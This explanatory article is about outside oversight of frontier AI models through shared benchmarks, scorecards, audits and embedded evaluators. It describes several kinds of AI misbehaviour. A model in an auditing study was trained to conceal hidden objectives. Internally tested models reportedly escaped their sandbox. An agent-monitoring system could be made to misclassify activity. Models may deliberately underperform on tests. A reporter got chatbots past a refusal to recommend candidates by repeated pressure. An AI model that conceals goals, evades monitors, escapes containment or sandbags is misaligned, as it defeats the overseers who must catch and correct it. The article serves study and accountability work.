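# Public and civil-society oversight of frontier AI models through standardised evaluation

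## What oversight by common tests means

Oversight by common tests is the idea that people outside the companies and governments that build the most capable AI models can hold the builders to account through tests that everyone runs, scores and reports in the same way. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already test their models before release, and several governments run institutes that test them too. People disagree about whether this testing gives outsiders any power over the builders or only gives them information.

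### Models, tests and audits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as performing no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of capability tests. An unchanged model therefore stops being a frontier model once it falls more than a year behind.

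An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based partly on interviews with 16 experts, contrasts this narrow sense with a broader one that includes a model's effects on people once it is in use. Two common kinds of evaluation are benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, so that readers can compare models. In red teaming, people attack the model to try to make it misbehave. Red teams can find faults that nobody thought to list, but their results are hard to compare because no two teams attack in quite the same way. A standardised evaluation uses common tasks, procedures, scoring and report formats. Benchmarks are the easiest kind to standardise.

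Even a perfectly comparable score can't show whether a model is fit for release without a stated standard to judge it against. According to Brundage and colleagues, that standard can come from the developer's own policies, the law, or the industry's informal best practice. The choice matters because a developer's own standard can be very easy to meet. They give the example of a company that claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

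An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it is broader than a test of one model. A test can show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether a thief could copy the model, whether staff use a version with fewer safeguards, or whether managers overruled the safety team to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues think that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company governance interact, and that even a model that customers never use can cause harm.

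### Black-box and deep access

What a tester can find out depends on how much access the developer gives. Black-box access means only sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three further kinds of access. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's inner workings. White-box access gives a full view, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and lets the tester train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Deep access is the umbrella term for these three kinds of access and interviews with staff.

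An experiment at Anthropic shows the difference. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on made-up documents describing 52 odd preferences of the automatic graders that developers use in training, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to cater to 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. The model also catered to the other five. The researchers asked four teams, who knew nothing about this training, to work out what was wrong with the model.

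Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a model whose odd behaviour anyone chatting with it could notice. It added chocolate to a sushi recipe and, when asked about it, made a vague remark about depth of flavour. Three teams had access to the model and a sample of its training data, and all three found the documents that revealed the cause. A fourth team, which had only black-box access, failed to find it.

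Marks and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this result. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. A small set of documents also stated the cause outright, which may have made the game unrealistically easy for anyone with the data.

After the model had learned from the documents, but before the researchers trained it to act on them, it catered to the graders' preferences at about the same rate as the ordinary model. Someone who had the files but could not query the model might well have expected it to include chocolate more often than it did. Documents and internals help to explain behaviour, but someone still has to run the model to establish what the behaviour is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit for much the same reason, arguing that outputs are concrete evidence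 about the particular system under examination. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, but object that outside audits of leading systems had mostly gone no further.

### Accountability in four questions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

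The last clause is contested. Some scholars require only explanation and debate, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences, an actor is only handing out information. He counts a ruined reputation as a consequence, along with fines and vetoes, and consequences need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Transparency similarly falls short because a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it.

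Applied to AI testing, the definition gives four questions to put to any arrangement:

- Do outsiders get information about what the developer tested and found, including what it would rather keep to itself?
- Can they ask questions, and does the developer have to answer?
- Can they pass judgement, by a criterion that the developer did not choose alone?
- Can consequences follow, whether outsiders impose them or a regulator, court or customer acts on what the outsiders found?

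Bovens's ideas should be applied to AI companies with some care, since he wrote about public officials. Officials have to account for their conduct largely because voters or their representatives gave them power. A private company has no such mandate, so its obligation has to come from a statute, a contract or its own promise, and a promise is the easiest of these to drop.

Bovens also doubted that organisations could be held to account directly by citizens and interest groups, which he calls social accountability. Such groups often cannot judge or sanction anyone, and it may be unclear who exactly the forum is. But he gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports online with figures that let parents compare schools. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the figures, yet Bovens reports that school heads increasingly felt obliged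 to account for themselves in public. Comparable scores might affect AI developers in the same way, although a school inspectorate has the state behind it and most AI benchmarks have no comparable backing.

### Who the outsiders are

Here, "the public" means people who use frontier models or are affected by them. "Civil society" means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as advocacy groups, charities, unions, consumer bodies and independent research groups. These organisations speak for parts of the public and sometimes disagree about what the public wants.

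A government testing institute answers to ministers or a president. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a White House office. A centre in that position may still run honest tests, but it reports first to the government of the day.

A paid audit is not public oversight either, because the auditor works under contract, often for a fee from the company it is checking. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, want auditors to disclose their financial ties and want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Even under their scheme, the full report goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else may get a summary or a redacted version. The Center for Democracy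 and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Institutes and auditors can both still act on the public's behalf. In the usual arrangement, which Bovens calls "diagonal" accountability, audit offices and inspectors have few powers of their own but report to a minister or parliament that has such powers. How much an institute or auditor helps the public therefore depends on where its findings end up and whether voters, courts or customers can act on them.

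### One result, from choice to consequence

A hypothetical case shows the many points at which outsiders can drop out of the oversight process. A developer is about to release a model. A common test for the model has 500 questions about medicine doses, and the standard allows dangerous answers to at most 1 per cent of them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that affected communities have little part in designing evaluations, and that policy proposals let companies pick which ones to run. For example, a patients' association might want questions in Spanish, worded the way a frightened parent would type them, but a committee of developers could choose 500 English questions from a medical exam without consulting the association. Sometimes outsiders cannot even learn the rules for testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that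 the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

The tester puts the questions to the model twice. With the consumer product's filters on, 4 answers out of 500 are dangerous, or 0.8 per cent. Through the bare interface that the developer sells to software firms, 30 are, or 6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but an outsider learns very little from them without knowing which version produced which. The tester may also be short of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patients' association can run the questions itself once the product is on sale, but by then it is too late to affect the release.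 According to Charnock and colleagues, the product's guardrails can also mask the model's capabilities, and usage limits can leave too few answers for a firm conclusion. The results can also mislead if the developer has trained the model on the test questions, or if the model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

The score depends on what the grader counts as dangerous. Suppose that ten more answers from the filtered product give the right dose but leave out a warning about mixing two drugs. If the grader counts these as dangerous, the total rises from 4 to 14, or 2.8 per cent, and the product fails. Outsiders cannot challenge that decision if they see the percentage but not the answers or the grading rules.

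*Publication.* The developer reports 0.8 per cent in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, and leaves out the 6 per cent. The tester knows the omitted figure but has signed a contract that gives the developer a say over what is published. This part of the story is plausible, since Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, and that published results rarely show whether someone softened or withheld bad news.

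In response to a test result, the developer can delay the release, add filters to the bare interface, or go ahead as planned. It may have a safety framework, a published policy listing the risks it tests for and what it will do if a result crosses a threshold, but it wrote that policy itself. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2024 said that evaluations do not always change what companies do or release. The institute proposed giving regulators the power to block a model that appears unsafe.

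Suppose instead that the developer reads the 6 per cent, fixes the interface and tells no one. Patients are safer, but nobody outside has held the developer to account. Something similar does happen. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers then dealt with before launch. The opposite can also happen, with every figure published and the product still on sale. Tests can therefore deliver either safety or accountability without the other, and people who disagree about oversight are often disagreeing about which of the two they want.

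### The arrangements so far, and five positions

Nearly all the early arrangements were voluntary. In 2023 and 2024 the major companies promised the British and American governments that they would let newly founded national institutes test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the American scheme by May 2026, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In Europe, a code of practice published in 2025 called for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but did not define the word. Lawmakers there and in some American states have begun to impose legal duties. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*, a newsletter on AI safety. By early December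 the six had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

There are five positions on what should come next. Supporters of open testing want the public and civil society to choose, run and publish tests themselves. Supporters of independent auditing reply that much of what matters is hidden from the public, so they want qualified outsiders to examine it inside the companies, with each audit graded by how much confidence it justifies. Others want governments to do the testing and require audits by law. Some would combine frontier development in a single project, run by or closely tied to a government or a coalition, and build accountability into it. Sceptics doubt that evaluation binds developers under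 any of these schemes, because a developer can carry on despite a bad result.

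## Open testing by the public and civil society

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and publish its answers. Supporters of open testing want to build oversight on that fact. Outsiders would write the benchmarks, attack the models and grade the companies themselves, mostly working with products already on sale and documents already published. Since they would sign no contract, no developer could pick the testers, veto a question or hold back a result. The argument has three steps:

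1. When testers share their questions, procedure and scoring, readers can compare models and other people can repeat the results.
2. When other people can repeat a test, they can catch a developer making a false claim, or a tester making one.
3. When a false claim or a dangerous fault becomes public, customers, journalists and legislators press the developer to fix it.

Open testing is attractive because nobody has to trust any particular tester. A reader who suspects an advocacy group of distorting its figures can rerun the questions.

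### How well the argument holds

Shared tests make models easier to compare. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University launched HELM, a public suite of benchmarks, in 2022. They found that the average language model had previously been tested on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models had no test in common. The team tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised the average to 96 per cent.

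Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Forum AI, a firm that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The failure rate rose to 90 per cent when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The 90 per cent figure therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with another group's count of factual errors alone.

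Repeating a test is hard because the product may have changed in the meantime. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers often need continued access to a fixed version of a model, which companies selling access to their own systems rarely provide. If the model scores better in a second test, outsiders often can't tell whether the first tester made a mistake or the company fixed the fault.

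Repeated testing is much better at refuting a claim of safety than at confirming one. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 tries, someone who asks 20 questions has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one, while someone who asks 300 has a 95 per cent chance. A group of volunteers can therefore find a fault that each of them alone would probably miss. But 300 safe answers do little to rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries, or one triggered by a question that nobody thought to ask.

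A claim also has to be specific before anyone can refute it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a broken commitment that outsiders could detect. xAI committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Most companies instead write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so no test result can show that they broke a commitment.

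Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. Customers probably exert the most pressure when a test shows one product doing much worse than its rivals, because they can switch to a better one. If all the products fail in the same way, customers have no reason to switch, and the pressure has to come from the press or legislators.

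### ASPIRE: six requirements for outside scrutiny

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that developers alone should not decide how to train, release and use frontier large language models. They list six requirements for effective outside scrutiny, whose initials spell ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. They define scrutiny as red teaming, auditing and research access, so the requirements apply to auditors invited by a company as well as to uninvited members of the public. Open testing meets some of the requirements well and others poorly.

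*Access* means that people scrutinising a model can reach the systems and information they need to answer their question. With an ordinary account, they can find out whether a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, but not what the company knew about the error before launch.

A *searching attitude* means looking for problems instead of working through a checklist. Uninvited testers tend to be good at this because nobody has given them a checklist, but that also makes their results as hard to compare as those of any red team. A programme of open testing therefore needs both people who explore and people who measure results on common questions, and a way to turn what the explorers find into new common questions.

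*Proportionality to the risks* means that the systems that could do the most harm get the most thorough scrutiny. Nobody directs the effort in open testing, and it may even go towards less serious risks. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers, unsure how companies will react, have an incentive to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or text instead of more shocking images.

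The main strength of open testing is its independence, because the developer neither chooses nor pays the testers. Independent testers can still be partial, as when a campaign group with no ties to OpenAI wants a particular result.

*Resources* include time, money and computing power, and *expertise* covers knowledge of the subject as well as of AI. A patients' association probably knows better than the developer what frightened parents ask about medicines, but few charities could safely judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues' list is most useful as a reminder that a group can be strong on one requirement and still fail because it lacks another. An independent expert with no access learns little, as does a well-equipped tester who isn't looking for problems.

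### Benchmarks and public red teaming

Universities, charities and commercial firms all run public benchmarks. Most need only an ordinary account or an API, an interface that lets software send questions to a model automatically. Researchers develop the prompts, collect the answers, establish the facts and then code each answer against them, as in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of election answers by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Establishing the facts is often the slow part, and a civil-society group's knowledge of its subject helps most there.

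Such benchmarks can find faults that a count of errors would miss, such as a correct answer that gives the voter no reliable place to check it. The States United Democracy Center (2026), an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026. It found that, despite improvements, the chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

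Public red-teaming events trade some of this order for more ideas. The best-known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The event's organisers included Rumman Chowdhury, one of Anderljung's co-authors. In 50-minute sessions, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models, trying to make them misbehave. The organisers reported that successful attacks often looked like ordinary requests, such as asking the model to write a story. The companies had agreed to supply the models, so the event doesn't show that the public can test models this way without the companies' permission.

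Smaller groups can bring in people who know the subject. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 exercise in which expert testers rated chatbots' answers to questions about voting. A majority of the testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, said that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. A majority vote is a sensible way to decide whether an answer misleads people, though a different panel might judge the same answers differently.

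Academics who attack released models without the developers' invitation have found deeper faults. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in safeguards when users write in languages with little online text, and ways to remove safeguards through the customisation services that the companies sell. These discoveries also helped the developers, whose safety teams are too small to represent all their users.

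### Scorecards of companies

A scorecard grades a company instead of a model. It is based on what the company has published, so it requires no access to the model and can cover matters that no chat session reveals, such as who inside the company has the power to stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 if it deals with it moderately well, and 100 if its treatment is exemplary. Other researchers on the team then checked the grades for consistency. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 grades, so companies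 can dispute the specific evidence behind a score.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the 12.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
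| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is evidence that the standard is not impossibly high. In governance especially, some company has already written down most of what the researchers ask for, and the others could copy it.

The scores measure promises, though, and a company may do better or worse than it promises. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a brief document from a careless company with a long one. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 per cent. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's grade, for example, covers its policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI's first edition,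 in 2024, drew on all the companies' public documents and not just their frameworks, so a change in a company's score between the two editions may reflect only the change of method.

Scorecards can give the same company very different scores. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they count only commitments in the framework, while other projects also give credit for safety research and system cards. That explanation is fair, but readers who want to know which company is safer still have to decide what "safer" should include.

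Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure companies' conduct. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight promises on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked these against evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

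On this scorecard, a company that publishes nothing about a commitment is marked as failing it. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies got zero. Some of them may have had excellent security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly developed models. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. They blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor companies' actions or report them to the public. They want future commitments to include a description of the evidence that would show a company had kept them.

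A scorecard can occasionally have legal force behind it. Stelling and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. An outsider who spots a violation could report it to the state, although they add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Reporting flaws, and protection for those who find them

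In computer security, people who find a serious flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately, give the company time to repair it, and then publish. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay for useful reports. OpenAI, for instance, invites outsiders to report bugs and security flaws and rewards valuable findings.

These schemes are poorly suited to AI safety research. According to *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), some companies reward people who find security flaws, but few strongly encourage research on safety. A hole that lets a thief read other people's chats is plainly a security flaw, but a model's willingness to explain how to make a poison when prompted in the right way may not count as one. This kind of fault may also affect several companies' models at once. Longpre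 and colleagues found that researchers differed widely on whether to warn a company first and whether to publish the prompts that worked.

Testers may also lose their accounts. To find out whether a model will help a criminal, a researcher has to ask it for the help a criminal would want, and the companies' terms of service forbid such requests. Longpre and colleagues write that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that other researchers feared lawsuits. Their account of how much this deters research is based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't measure how much research was prevented. A deterrent effect is still plausible, because a researcher who loses an account also loses the means to do other work.

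"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two kinds of safe harbour. The legal kind is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical kind protects their accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or it could explain suspensions and offer a proper appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

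One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues would address this with rules of conduct and institutions that vouch for people. Vouching, however, moves the power to grant permission from the company to a university, where a journalist or a small charity may know nobody. An appeal open to everyone would fit open testing better, but it would come only after the company had interrupted the work.

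HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-reporting programmes for other firms, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. Organisations that adopt it give researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that it covers researchers who study safety and other unexpected behaviour, but that it is voluntary. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

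### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a good subject for open testing because the questions had checkable answers and wrong answers could make people lose their vote. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) describes a study that her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group.

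The researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products (Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode) on questions about 63 close races for Congress and state governorships. They took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to avoid inventing ones that nobody asks. The questions covered voting rules, candidates' backgrounds and policies, and who was likely to win. Other questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates in ten especially important races. In September the researchers added Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

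The main error rates come from an October sample of those answers. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, turning up on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error.

The chatbots differed widely around these averages. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If the seven products supplied equal shares of the sample, the other four gave such answers about 7 per cent of the time. A voter's choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the choice of question did. A company acting alone would have had little reason to publish this comparison.

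The chatbots refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32 per cent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. Only 15 per cent of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR on 2 November, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), describes the companies' replies. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

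Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since voters mostly use the consumer product and testing anything else may mislead. But Aciman said only that safeguards *may* have been missing, and Anthropic was well placed to run the same questions on its own website and publish the results. The nonprofit's reply is also hard to assess because its comparison was internal. Critics can't repeat the test now to settle the matter, because the deadlines have passed and the products have changed. Publishing the paired answers at the time would have settled most of the dispute.

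Microsoft did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson, Jessica Dash, said the company had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". She did not say what had changed or whether the study had prompted the changes. Her statement is some evidence that publishing such findings puts pressure on companies, but only asking Copilot the same questions again could show whether it had become more accurate.

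NPR also ran a smaller, more probing test. A reporter posed as three different New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporter claimed to be in a hurry and pressed them two or three times, all but Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. Grok gave its list after saying that it "can't and won't" tell anyone how to vote. OpenAI objected that the reporter was trying to provoke a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. Typical use affects how often the fault occurs, but users can apparently still get around a rule against recommending candidates by claiming to be in a hurry and repeating the request.

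The study gave outsiders information and grounds for judgement, and NPR got answers from several companies. But no company had to answer, and SpaceX, which owns Grok, faced no consequences for not replying to NPR.

### What black-box testing cannot reach

An error rate shows how often a chatbot gets a question wrong, but only the company knows how many people asked it. Aciman told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published a month after the vote, used a much broader category and reported that more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. The two figures don't conflict, but they give very different impressions of how much the errors matter. Anthropic chose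 which to publish and when, and outside testers can't check either figure.

Outsiders also usually cannot tell why a model behaved well. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses a request, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined, or the website may have cut off the answer. The difference matters because a model that would help build a weapon is safe only while its filter works.

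The largest gap in public testing is models that the public can't use. Some are never released, or are released only after the company's staff have used them for months to write software or do research. Such a model could damage the company's systems, or an insider could misuse it. California requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, so outsiders can at least grade what developers promise, but they can't test the models themselves.

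## Independent auditors with access inside the companies

Supporters of independent auditing point first to the models that the public can't test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, attributes such incidents to weak monitoring and containment that outsiders had never properly examined. Even a perfect benchmark of OpenAI's public products would not have revealed these weaknesses.

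Brundage and colleagues argue that companies can't justify trust just by publishing more. Some of the decisive facts are confidential for good reason. A full account of a company's filters, for example, would help criminals get round them. Other facts need an expert to interpret them, since few people could tell from a training log whether anything was wrong. The public therefore needs someone to examine this information on its behalf and report a conclusion, much as investors rely on accountants who have seen a company's books.

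Companies also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell these from secrets kept for other reasons. This is probably the best reason to give auditors access. An auditor who has seen the material can tell the public whether it contains evidence of a problem without revealing the details.

Brundage and colleagues expect published information to become less useful over time. When several models work together, their final answer gives fewer clues about how they reached it. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests.

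Some evidence suggests that auditors working inside a company can find flaws that outsiders can't. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would probably then escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This was a small trial at one company, but an outsider with an ordinary account would be very unlikely to find the same flaw.

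The argument shows that someone should look inside the companies, but not who should do it. Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to do most of the auditing, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They want governments to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues distinguish a frontier AI audit from other outside checks by its "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors use that access to verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and to judge the company's practices against a standard. In the earlier example of medicine doses, an auditor could confirm the published figure of 0.8 per cent and would also learn about the unpublished 6 per cent.

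Audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a model, for instance in a cyberattack
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended
- thieves stealing or tampering with a model or users' data
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with chatbots, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. But the researchers deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills or AI transforming the economy, so a trade union worried about its members' jobs would learn little from even the most thorough audit.

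Auditors would examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might clear a company's main product without seeing a riskier version built for one customer. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when other software breaks the job into steps that look innocent. A company with a well-guarded public website might also guard its model weights poorly, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

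### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much auditors take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion rather than how well the company did, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026. The dates for the top two levels also assume heavy investment.

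| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and can query several versions of the model, turn the safety filters on and off, read a few internal documents and interview key staff. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so would miss an undisclosed model or any deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the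 system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets a partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of the training logs, and records of release decisions and past incidents. It interviews staff in several departments, reruns some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't deceiving it and that the parts it sampled resemble the rest.

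At AAL-3, several auditors have full access to every model and can examine any system or decision as it happens. They also keep accounts of the company's computing power, because training a large model takes so much of it that a gap in the accounts could reveal a secret training run. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. They would catch most concealment, but a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on them when the stakes were very high.

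At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Separate teams carry out inspections at short notice, use logs that reveal tampering, and take some chips apart to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because it might let the United States and China check that each is keeping an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available.

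The levels make it harder to oversell an audit. In finance, the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while accountants promise much less. Stating the level would let readers see what the auditor had assumed. As auditing now stands, both of the easier levels assume that the company is honest. People who suspect a developer of lying would need AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult at the time of writing.

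An audit's conclusion can also go out of date within days, because companies change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Conditions for working inside a company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of the access an employee has. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, welcomed the idea and set out what would make it credible. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The letter has five conditions:

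1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay never depends on what they find.
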